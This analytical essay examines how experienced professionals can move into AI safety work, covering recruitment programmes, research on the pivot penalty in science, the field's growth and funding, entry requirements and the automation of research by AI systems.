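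The first workshop, planned for 11 to 13 September 2026 in Berkeley, offered free travel, meals and accommodation. Participants would meet people from AI safety organisations, hear about salaries and grants, and get support afterwards. Applicants needed a working knowledge of AI safety and clear signs of success in their own careers. It is too early to judge whether the workshop helps people get jobs.

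Praxis invited people who hadn't asked to join. Its organisers used competition results to pick 40 of the best competitive debaters of the past two decades, including 20 national champions, and invited them to Berkeley for a weekend in August 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the aim as introducing them to AI safety and, with luck, convincing them. The organisers have since been helping interested debaters with their applications. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests trying the same with mathematicians and physicists. Someone could also try it with safety engineers, though the best ones would be harder to identify because they have no comparable rankings.

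A commenter worried that brilliant debaters might talk the field into the wrong strategy. The same difficulty would arise with any profession, because a record of success shows that someone is good at their present work, and Praxis has to guess how much of that ability will carry over.

### Does difficult entry select for commitment?

The same commenter defended difficult entry as a test of commitment, which an organiser can't easily judge in advance. They wanted the field to understand what purpose its obstacles served before removing them.

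The reply was that help doesn't remove the main obstacle. Even with a workshop and a grant, a successful professional has to give up a good career for an uncertain one, and would have little reason to do so unless they cared about AI risk. This is a fair point about people with good careers to lose, but it's less convincing about someone who has just been made redundant.

Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a move similar to Marais's, thought the field might be selecting people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving because she had a family and needed an income. Marais wondered whether some of this selection was appropriate, since organisations that depend on a small number of donors can't offer anyone much security.

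Commitment also matters more for some jobs than others. One participant in the discussion recalled people's fear that research fellowships would train clever people who then went to work for companies such as xAI, but saw little danger in a web designer or personnel manager making the same move. An uncommitted manager might still leave for better pay, as managers in any industry might.

Employers can't easily tell whether an applicant keeps trying because of greater commitment or greater savings. Suppose two applicants are equally committed, but one can live without a salary for 18 months and the other for only four. After six months, only the first is still applying, and an employer could mistake the larger savings for greater commitment.

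Employers have better ways to judge commitment than expecting a lot of unpaid work. Accepting a lower salary shows commitment, and people can do it without 18 months of savings. A software engineer who had been volunteering for an organisation working on AI and animals would happily have taken a large pay cut to do the work full time, but wasn't willing to do the huge amount of unpaid work needed to get a post. Another commenter suggested short paid projects, such as hiring someone briefly to improve a recruitment process. Helen could do one during her annual leave, and the organisation would get some useful work even if it never hired her.

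### Should a well-paid engineer stay and donate?

A commenter on Chapman's account asked whether he had considered earning to give, which means keeping a well-paid job and donating part of the salary. The commenter argued that Chapman, with decades of specialist knowledge, would do more good that way than by searching for years while his chances fell with age. Another commenter replied that Chapman had been ready to retire, was inclined to do things himself, and had leadership experience that the field lacked. Chapman agreed that donating might do more good, and sooner, but he was somewhat burned out in his old job and wanted to be personally involved.

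Whether he was right to move depends partly on who would have had the job otherwise. Helen's household has $1,500 a month left over, so it could give $18,000 a year. If she became an operations director and the runner-up would have been nearly as good, her move would add very little, and the organisation would have been better off with the runner-up and Helen's $18,000. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty for a year, her work would probably be worth far more than her donation.

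Her chance of getting the post matters too. Suppose she would be worth $100,000 a year more to the organisation than the person it would otherwise have hired, and she has a 25% chance of finding such a post. Her expected contribution is then $25,000 a year, only a little more than she could donate. If her chance is 10%, her expected contribution is $10,000, and she should stay in her current job. Job seekers rarely know their added value or their chance of being hired, but reaching several final interviews would be a reason to raise their estimate of that chance.

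The value of a donation also depends on how much other funding AI safety has. Two people discussing Marais's account wondered whether stock market flotations, such as Anthropic's, would bring in a lot more. If Anthropic's employees donate much of their gains, another $18,000 will make less difference, and organisations will have more posts to fill.

Helen doesn't have to choose straight away. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises people to start doing the work they want to do without waiting to be hired. A commenter added that most people can find four to eight hours a week for this alongside a job, and should decide separately whether to start and whether to resign. Helen could work on AI safety on Saturdays and keep donating until somebody offers her a job. She could then choose knowing what the job was, what it paid and perhaps how hard it had been to fill.

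## What does research on people who change fields show?

Helen can learn little about her odds from the small surveys and personal accounts in AI safety. Studies of scientists and inventors who changed fields are far larger and include many people whose new work did badly. On average, the further people move from their previous field, the less successful their new work is.

### How impact falls with distance

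The largest study is *The Pivot Penalty in Research* by Hill, Yin and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2025. They compare the journals a researcher cites in a new paper with the journals the same person cited over the previous three years. Each set of citations becomes a vector, a list with one number per journal, and the distance between the vectors is the pivot size:

pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

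Pivot size is 0 if a person cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if they cite none of the journals they cited before. Suppose a chemical engineer has cited one chemical engineering journal 8 times and one statistics journal 6 times. The engineer's next paper cites the statistics journal 6 times and a machine learning journal 8 times. The two vectors of citation counts each have length 10 and overlap only in statistics, so the pivot size is 1 − (6 × 6)/(10 × 10) = 0.64.

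Hill and colleagues did this for 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, and something similar for 1.8 million US patents. Papers with the smallest pivots had about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest had about 55% fewer. The decline appeared in 93.5% of 153 scientific fields, and in most fields it has become steeper over time. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were later published, compared with about two thirds of those with the largest.

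A paper can be useful without being cited much. One that prevents an explosion at a plant may have five citations. Hill and colleagues also looked at how often patents cite a paper, and at how a company's share price moves on the day it receives a patent. Both measures were lower for large pivots. But neither is a good measure for AI safety, where a finding that persuades a company to delay a model might well lower the company's share price.

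In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper suggested that the rewards of moving might come later, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The published version addresses much of this criticism. The pivot penalty is similar whether Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when they replace the journals with 154 broad fields.

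### Is the move itself to blame?

Weaker researchers may change subject more often. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the most cited 5% in its field and year. In one sample, papers with a pivot size of 1 were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be hits than those with a pivot size of 0. Among papers by the same researcher, the gap was 4.1 points, so almost half of the original difference came from differences between the researchers who change subject and those who don't.

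Comparing papers by the same person in the same journal reduced the gap by another quarter, to 3.1 points. Papers in one journal have passed similar reviewers and reach similar readers, so getting into a less prominent journal may explain some of the penalty, but not most of it.

Retractions offer another test, because they push people out of a line of research whether or not they are good at it. Hill and colleagues followed researchers who had cited someone else's paper at least twice before it was retracted. Compared with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, the affected researchers then moved slightly further from their previous work (0.037 on the pivot scale), and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

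If the move caused all of that fall, a pivot of 1 would lower the chance of a hit by about 19 percentage points, which is impossible for someone who starts near the average of 5%. The retraction probably also hurt these researchers in other ways, such as by discrediting work they had built on the retracted paper. They also had to move at short notice, whereas someone who prepares for a year before entering AI safety might do better.

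### Older researchers and new subjects

Older researchers don't seem to face a much larger penalty for a move of the same size. Across all researchers, the penalty is about a third larger 20 years into a career than at the start. But when Hill and colleagues compared each person's papers with one another, in smaller samples with equal publication rates, the penalty was larger early in a career, at 5.0 points in the first three years and 3.1 points after ten or more. That difference could easily be due to chance. Helen's 22 years in chemical plants matter more for how far she has to move than for the penalty for a move of a given size.

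The penalty may be weaker when a subject is new to everyone. Among 2020 papers on COVID-19, larger pivots were associated with worse journal placement in 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers that year. AI safety was similarly new in 2017, when hardly anyone had long experience of it. However, many fields had few COVID-19 papers, and small samples push the figure towards 50% by chance. Hill and colleagues still find a substantial penalty for COVID-19 research as a whole.

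Ten fields show the opposite pattern, with larger moves doing slightly better. They include distributed computing and computer hardware, which is mildly encouraging for hardware engineers. But the ten fields account for only 0.18% of papers, and artificial intelligence isn't one of them.

Newcomers may do worse partly because they don't build enough on what a field already knows. Highly cited papers tend to combine mostly familiar knowledge with a few unusual additions. Papers with large pivots have the unusual additions but less of the familiar knowledge. A safety engineer might therefore do better to improve one step of a standard model evaluation than to propose an entirely new method. A lack of familiar knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty for pivoting remains among papers that are about equally conventional.

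### Changing subject before a PhD

In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), Xiang, David and colleagues studied people earlier in their careers, using 171,347 PhD applications to a large US university between 2013 and 2023. They measured the distance between two subjects by how much the wording of their research abstracts differs. The distance from physics to astronomy is 0.32, for example, and from psychology to neuroscience it is 0.64.

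More than a third of the PhD applicants wanted to change subject. After adjustment for grades, test scores and other differences, the average change of subject reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower had about the same effect. Students who changed subject graduated more slowly, but they published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. A PhD gives people several years to catch up, which an employer is unlikely to offer Helen.

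The admissions figures don't clearly show that a long move is worse than a short one. Before the adjustments, applicants who had moved a short way were 1.4 points less likely to get in than those who had stayed in their subject, and those who had moved further were 1.2 points less likely. The main analysis fits a straight line to distance, and the line would slope downwards even if every change of subject reduced the chance of admission equally.

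Having a recommender who publishes in the new field seems to help a lot. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants who had one, although the result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance, and not on the main one. The recommender may not be the cause, because applicants usually get such a reference by working or studying in the new field, and admissions committees might value that experience instead.

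### Outsiders after the death of a leading scientist

Outsiders can do very well in the right circumstances. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still doing research, comparing their narrow subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, and everyone else published 8.6% more. That increase was greatest among the most cited papers, with 38% more in the top 1% by citations and about the same number as before in the bottom quarter. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

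The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, since the growth was larger where the star had been especially accomplished. The growth also seemed larger where the remaining researchers were less tightly connected, but that difference was not statistically significant.

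These results are compatible with the pivot penalty because most of the newcomers came from nearby fields. Azoulay and colleagues could identify only staff of US medical schools and people with NIH grants, so the newcomers they studied were biomedical researchers changing specialism, not engineers from other industries. The study also counts published papers, so it leaves out anyone who tried to enter and never published. The newcomers didn't produce more work in total, because they wrote less in their old subfields.

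Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other fields. They add that keeping outsiders away might even help a very young field, where shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. AI safety is young enough to take that argument seriously, but the argument supports teaching newcomers the assumptions at least as much as turning them away.

### The physicists who entered molecular biology

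The physicists who took up biology between the 1930s and the 1950s are the best-known example of a successful move to a distant field. Xiang and colleagues, citing Michel Morange's *A History of Molecular Biology*, write that the physicists' quantitative and structural approaches helped launch molecular biology.

Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist from Berlin, went to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. He meant to study the genetics of fruit flies but found the specialist papers very hard to get through. He then met Emory Ellis, a biochemist who was growing bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and joined him. Few people worked on these viruses, so Delbrück had much less to read, and the experiments were quick and gave results that were easy to count.

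In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, published a study of how bacteria become resistant to a virus. If contact with the virus made some of them resistant, similar cultures should contain similar numbers of resistant cells. If the average were 10, hardly any culture would have more than 20. But if resistance came from chance mutations while the bacteria were multiplying, an early mutation would leave many descendants. One that happened seven generations before the test would leave 2⁷ = 128 resistant cells. Most cultures would have few resistant cells, and an occasional one would have hundreds. Luria's cultures varied enormously, so the mutations must have happened before contact with the virus. Luria had thought of the experiment, and Delbrück worked out the mathematics.

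Francis Crick, a physicist who had designed naval mines during the war, turned to biology in 1947, at 31. He had to learn biology, organic chemistry and X-ray crystallography, and six years later he and the biologist James Watson proposed the structure of DNA. They relied on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told them they were using the wrong chemical forms of DNA's bases.

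The physicists' habit of looking for simple systems and counting carefully was useful in biology, but some of their expectations were wrong. Delbrück had hoped the study of life would reveal new laws of physics, and it didn't. People remember Delbrück and Crick because they succeeded, so their careers can't show how many physicists tried biology and gave up. Their careers do show how much even brilliant newcomers depended on colleagues who already knew the subject. The physicists now in AI safety have often had to learn programming, just as Crick had to learn chemistry.

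### The age of successful founders

Helen might prefer to start an organisation, and her age needn't deter her. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues studied the founders of successful US companies in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), using official records of firms, workers and owners. Founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies were on average 45 when they started. Results were similar for high-technology companies.

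But founders who had already worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed, an advantage that someone changing fields may give up. If Helen founded a company to test the AI systems that control chemical plants, she would know her customers' work very well. If she founded an interpretability research group, her 22 years of experience would help her manage it but not choose its research. Growth is also a poor measure of success for many AI safety organisations, because a nonprofit that persuades three AI companies to fix a dangerous fault might never need more than ten staff.

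### Two expectations to test in AI safety

If AI safety resembles other fields, short moves should succeed more often than long ones. The length of a move depends on both the person and the job. For Helen, managing a nonprofit's operations would be a fairly short move, analysing the hazards of a model release would be longer, and training neural networks would be longer still.

Fellowship programmes could test this by comparing how mentors later rate fellows from distant and nearby fields who only just got in. Comparing how many offers each group gets wouldn't work, because a scoring formula like MATS's already marks down distant experience. If the fellows from distant fields get better ratings, the formula is probably too harsh on distance, and if they get worse ones, it is probably too lenient.

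The expectation may not hold in a young field, which has less accumulated knowledge to master, as Delbrück found with bacteriophages. In AI safety, few people have decades of experience deciding when a model is safe to release, but anyone who wants to train models has a large machine learning literature to catch up on. Distance should therefore matter more for research engineers than for people who design release procedures.

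Collaborators inside the field should also help, as the physicists' partnerships and the PhD references both suggest. The evidence from established researchers is less encouraging. Hill and colleagues found that people who make large moves tend to work with more new co-authors but still face the penalty. However, a new co-author isn't necessarily an expert in the new field and may be just as unfamiliar with it.

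An advice service could test whether inside collaborators help newcomers find jobs by picking half of its clients at random and introducing each of them to an AI safety researcher or manager for a small joint project. Simply comparing newcomers who have such collaborators with those who don't would be misleading, because experts choose to work with the most promising people. If 20% of clients normally find a job in the field within a year and the introductions raise this to 30%, the service would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more people than High Impact Professionals took in its first seven rounds, so several services would probably have to run the experiment together.

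## Has it become harder to enter as the field has grown?

Newcomers may do better while a subject is new to everyone, and AI safety is becoming more established each year. The field has far more jobs than it had in 2017, but far more people want them. Whether entry has become harder depends on whether the number of jobs or the number of applicants has grown faster, and the answer is different for a graduate who wants to do research and an engineer with twenty years' experience.

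### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Technical work grew from about 300 to 600, and non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, from about 100 to 500. For the 2025 figures, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each one worked on AI safety.

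A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that this counts only people at AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who study the same problems under other names, people who do safety work at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and many Chinese groups. The list counted 10 people at the Center, which had about 18 doing technical work. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising as more organisations were found, and suggested that the true number of technical people in 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than estimated.

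Conference papers also suggest that the count misses many academics. One project used a language model to classify every paper accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on its title and abstract. The model classed 8.3% of the 2026 papers as AI safety, up from 0.3% in 2019. Only about 16% of the 2026 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine safety papers in 2019. The categories are broad and the search missed some links, but most of the authors probably work outside the organisations McAleese counted. University machine learning groups may therefore be an overlooked way in for newcomers.

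*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* called for a reliable 2026 count of the field's workforce, but nobody seems to have published one. If the field has kept growing by 25% a year, it had nearly 1,400 FTEs by September 2026.

The 25% is a rough figure from Ryan Kidd of MATS, who cited McAleese's work when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution. McAleese's model gives each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 people on Google DeepMind's safety team in 2010 and misses growth inside existing organisations. Comparing the separate 2022 and 2025 counts avoids this problem and gives 40% a year, but some of that increase comes from more generous counting. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was counted as about 4 people in 2022 and 25 in 2025, although one of its staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The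 real rate is probably between 25% and 40%.

### Applicants and places

Kidd gave several other growth rates in the same interview, in January 2026.

| What is growing | Increase per year |
|---|---|
| People working in AI safety | About 25% |
| Applications for MATS fellowships | 40% to 70% |
| Applications to be a MATS mentor | About 50% |
| Applications to BlueDot's courses | About 370% |
| Staff at FAR.AI | About 100% |
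| Anthropic's alignment science team | About 200% |

Kidd attributes BlueDot's figure to very good marketing and doesn't expect it to last. He cites FAR.AI and Anthropic as examples of fast-growing employers, so they aren't typical. The number of would-be mentors has grown about as fast as the number of would-be fellows, which suggests fellowships could expand to meet demand more easily than employers could.

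Suppose applicants increase by 50% a year and places by 25%. Over three years, the number of applicants per place is multiplied by:

(1.50 ÷ 1.25)³ = 1.2³ ≈ 1.73

This is a rise of 73%, so a programme that had 10 applicants for each place would have about 17. If places grew by 40% a year instead, the rise would be only 23%, so the estimate depends heavily on the field's growth rate, which is uncertain.

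Applications can also increase much faster than the number of people applying. If 100 people each apply to two programmes one year, and 120 people apply to an average of two and a half the next, applications rise by 50%, from 200 to 300, but the number of applicants rises by only 20%. If the number of places has risen by 25%, competition has eased slightly, even though every programme reports a large increase in applications.

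Something similar is happening in the wider labour market, where AI makes it quick to adapt a CV to each vacancy. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said that job seekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic and that employers find it harder to tell who can do the job (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Burleigh also cites the job search platform Simplify, which found that job seekers sent an average of 45 applications a month in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024. Neither figure is specific to AI safety. AI-written applications are probably a smaller problem for programmes that set hours of tests, because a language model can fill in the form in a minute but the applicant still has to do the tests.

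The growth in applications to MATS has other causes too. MATS had only recently started advertising, which attracts curious people as well as strong candidates. It also planned three programmes for 2026 instead of two, so one person could apply three times that year. Its acceptance rate in summer 2026 was still within the range of its figures for the previous summer.

### Entry requirements from 2015 to 2026

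Around 2015, there was very little to apply for in AI safety. Someone who was in the field then recalls at most 30 people researching catastrophic risks from AI. Of the 70 technical groups and individuals on McAleese's 2025 list, only five had started by 2015, and 30 have started since the beginning of 2023. With so few employers in 2015, there were hardly any standard requirements for applicants. A newcomer presumably had to interest one of the existing groups personally or find someone willing to pay for independent work.

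By 2018, AI safety had jobs with recognisable requirements. An 80,000 Hours guide from that year set out what software engineers needed, and Daniel Ziegler met the standard for OpenAI's safety team after about six weeks of study. He did not need a fellowship, published safety research or a reference from an AI safety organisation.

Entry requirements were still fairly informal around 2022. MATS's pilot programme had no open applications. It took about five people, including Kidd, all nominated by the organisers of an introductory course. This made entry easy for people who had taken the course and impressed the organisers, but shut out engineers who had never heard of it. At Anthropic, Andy Jones had recently been telling great software engineers that they needed little besides their engineering skill.

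In 2026, Kidd told applicants that they needed a strong piece of work with their name on it, good coding skills or skill with AI tools, and references from people whom employers trust. Even a MATS fellowship often isn't enough if the fellow doesn't produce good work. Some mentors want to see work before the fellowship starts. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend about ten hours investigating something inside a language model and present what they found, and he lets them use AI to help.

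Ziegler mainly had to show that he could learn the work, whereas applicants now often have to show that they have already done some, partly because there are now places to do it. In 2018 there were hardly any research fellowships, so an employer couldn't reasonably expect a candidate to have completed one. Once thousands of people have, an employer with 300 CVs can screen out applicants who haven't. Fellowships may therefore help individual newcomers enter the field while raising the standard for everyone else.

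The comparison probably exaggerates the change somewhat. The 2018 guide and Jones's essay were written to persuade engineers to apply, which was a reason to make entry sound achievable. Both also focused on engineers, while Kidd was talking mostly about researchers.

Some requirements have eased. Several companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews, which helps people who understand a problem well but write code slowly. Kidd expects AI to keep reducing the technical skill that research requires and increasing the value of managing people.

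### More ways in

If Helen had tried to move in 2017, she would have had little competition, but there were almost no jobs to apply for. Small research groups didn't need a director of operations, no government had an institute for testing advanced AI, and AI companies weren't publishing safety cases for their models.

The field now offers many more kinds of work. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* has separate guides to technical research, policy, field-building, security and hardware. Governments have become substantial employers. The UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office all opened in 2023 or 2024, and together they account for about 135 of the 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count. But they may not have many openings at any one time. One snapshot of the UK institute's jobs page showed eight listings. At least four only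 invited expressions of interest, and three others were for a senior engineer or a team lead.

Paid training has expanded too, including for people who already have careers. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that accept people from outside universities and AI companies and that are free, cover costs or pay a stipend. Most say they don't require a PhD or published machine learning research. Additions by November 2026 included the Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. Two others grew out of the Generator Residency: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people who want to move into policy.

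Application periods are short, and many programmes starting that winter had already closed. Larkin advises people to fill in programmes' forms to be notified of the next round. This is useful for someone like Helen, who could easily spend October preparing an application for a programme that closed in September.

Vacancies seem to be increasing as well. LinkedIn reported a 91% rise in AI safety vacancies over twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That is faster than the growth in MATS's applications, but LinkedIn's definition covers much more than work to reduce catastrophic risks. The report's examples include an Anthropic analyst who enforces rules on child safety, a Google strategist for child and family policy, and a Meta programme manager who works on compliance. These are worthwhile jobs, and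 some might suit a career changer, but the rise in such vacancies is weak evidence about openings at organisations such as METR or FAR.AI.

### Does money limit the number of places?

Money is probably a smaller obstacle than it was. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, expected to distribute about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. If a post costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $1 billion would pay for 4,000 people for a year, more than three times as many as McAleese counted in 2025. Much of the money will go on other things, such as computing power, but the total is large enough that something besides money must be holding back hiring, and employers blame the shortage of people who can supervise newcomers.

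Another obstacle is the shortage of grantmakers. If all 30 to 60 of the world's AI safety grantmakers shared that $1 billion equally, each would have to place roughly $17 million to $33 million a year. One $5 million grant to an established organisation takes far less of their time than a hundred grants of $50,000 to people changing career. So an engineer who needs six months' living costs can fail to get funding even when the field has plenty of money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic funding and doesn't support some categories of project. People working in those categories may benefit little when its budget grows.

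Foundations are hiring. Longview Philanthropy grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could bring much more money into the field. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires, and the company matches their gifts of stock with shares of its own. This matching is expensive, and *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that the company disclosed the cost to prospective investors before the listing.

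Little of this can have created jobs yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price may fall before then. The donors also have many other causes to choose from, and Pollard spoke to poverty and wild animal welfare charities that hope for a share. If 1% of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide $112 million a year, enough for about 450 posts at $250,000 each. That would be a big increase for a field of this size, provided employers could find people to manage the new staff.

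Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization might grow a lot, partly to spend faster in response to the expected donations. Others had been preparing for them since the previous December. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives the reasoning of Jeff Kaufman, of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. If a charity will soon have far more money, a small donation is worth more to it now than later. By that reasoning, if Helen gives away her spare $18,000, she should do so before the new money arrives.

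The source of the money might also affect which jobs it creates. One participant in an online discussion feared that people distributing Anthropic's wealth would feel pressure to accept the company's view that more talent and money can solve alignment. In that case, research groups would gain more jobs than organisations campaigning to stop AI development.

### Junior researchers

Junior researchers can now find training more easily, but getting a job afterwards has probably become harder. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 25% in a year adds about 275 posts. If 10% of its people also leave and their employers replace them, that makes about 385 openings, including senior and non-research posts. In 2026, 2,000 or more people are expected to finish fellowships, so there won't be enough openings for all of them, even allowing for those who go back to university or do two fellowships.

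Kidd has seen many people do a moderate amount of retraining and then fail to get hired, because a fast-growing organisation must consider whether each hire justifies the extra management. He recalled one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team who had 18 direct reports. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts that the need for junior researchers will fall further. Kidd is more optimistic about the very best, who he thinks will always find work in AI safety. That doesn't help people who are good but not exceptional, who might well have got in with Ziegler's six weeks of preparation in 2018.

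### Senior researchers

Entry has almost certainly become easier for people who can already lead research close to AI safety. Employers have money to hire them, and programmes have started to create places for them. The Anthropic Residency is one example, and in early 2026 MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. A machine learning professor who became interested in AI safety in 2015 could have approached only a handful of groups, whereas there are now dozens.

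A professor of fluid mechanics has gained less from the field's growth. There are more groups to approach and more programmes to apply to, but employers hiring someone to supervise others from the first month want a person who already knows the research. The professor might first have to spend a year in a junior post, where there is more competition.

### Engineers with a scarce speciality

Security engineers have benefited most clearly. Employers named information security as a particular need in a 2023 survey, and demand was still strong in 2026. Programmes such as M3 now teach experienced security professionals what they need to know about AI, which few programmes did before. But other industries want the same people. InternetUA cites an official US forecast that employment of information security analysts will grow by 21% between 2025 and 2035, so AI safety organisations will have to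 compete for them on pay.

There is more AI safety work that hardware engineers and systems safety engineers could do than in 2017, but it isn't clear that the number of vacancies has caught up. Helen can now point to safety cases that AI companies have published and explain how she would improve them, which nobody could have done in 2017. But many job advertisements still ask for machine learning experience first, and the number of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety has grown much faster than the number of safety engineers.

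### Generalists

Senior generalists have more openings than ever because larger organisations need more management, but they also have more context to learn. In 2017 a determined newcomer could have read much of the important work and met many of the people doing it. By 2025 McAleese's lists had about 115 entries, and a programme manager might need to know what several dozen of them do and which ones disagree. Weronika Zurek, who wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, learned this context during six months on the Astra fellowship's field-building track, and can't imagine becoming a field-builder from outside without a similar opportunity. Very few programmes offer one, so junior generalists face much the same crowd of applicants as junior researchers, with fewer places to train.

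Grantmaking may be the best opening for generalists if the new donations arrive. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs to 24 May 2026 because too few people had applied. Helen has spent years deciding which repairs a chemical plant most needs when the budget is limited, and some of that judgement would be useful. She would still have to learn enough about AI safety to tell a good research proposal from a bad one.

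## Does the automation of research shorten the time in which a newcomer is useful?

Today's vacancies are for work that people do in 2026, but an engineer who starts retraining now may not be ready to apply until 2028 or later. By then, AI may do most of the tasks they trained for. Retraining takes the same time whether the new skill stays useful for fifteen years or for one, so the faster research changes, the harder it is to justify long retraining.

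AI companies already use AI for much of their research. OpenAI reports that its coding agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday and that it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*). Many newcomers hope to start with roughly intern-level work.

### What employers expected in late 2025

The employers MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. They expected to need more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years.

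Employers also found that senior engineers used AI agents much better than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code that somebody has to rewrite later. Helen would count as junior here despite her years in chemical plants, because she can't spot a badly organised program.

These forecasts come from people who were hiring at the time, and they may be wrong about the timing. MATS Research thinks such predictions are right in direction but could change. It says AI companies still want people who run experiments quickly, but that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years. Someone who chooses what to study from current job advertisements may therefore be training for work that employers already expect AI to take over.

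A newcomer can respond to automation by spending less time learning to carry out experiments and more time learning which ones are worth doing. This makes sense only if AI is slow to acquire research taste.

### AI's skill at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. Each tested model described its experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. This kept models from gaining an advantage by being better programmers.

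Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each of eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. The 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, had the same coding agent and limits as the models, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

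Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, which means it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 40. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

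This weakens the advice to rely on research taste. Suppose an engineer read the employers' forecasts in late 2025 and began two years of practice at designing experiments. Within a year, a model could do this better than the specialists, for about a thirtieth of the cost.

The result may not carry over fully to AI safety, because every task had a quick and reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran versions of four tasks without telling the models how the work would be scored. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Much of AI safety resembles these versions; for example, researchers have no reliable score for whether a model is secretly deceiving its users.

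The models' lack of originality should not give newcomers much comfort. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, and 92% of them followed a known recipe or combined known parts.

### Choosing what to work on

AI seems weaker at picking problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, then compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Chance would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%.

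The 77% figure overstates how reliable people usually are. It covers only pairs of proposals that the researchers felt strongly about after discussing their disagreements and scored clearly differently. Before the discussions, they agreed only 53% of the time. A newcomer who hopes to learn this kind of judgement will therefore struggle to tell whether they are improving.

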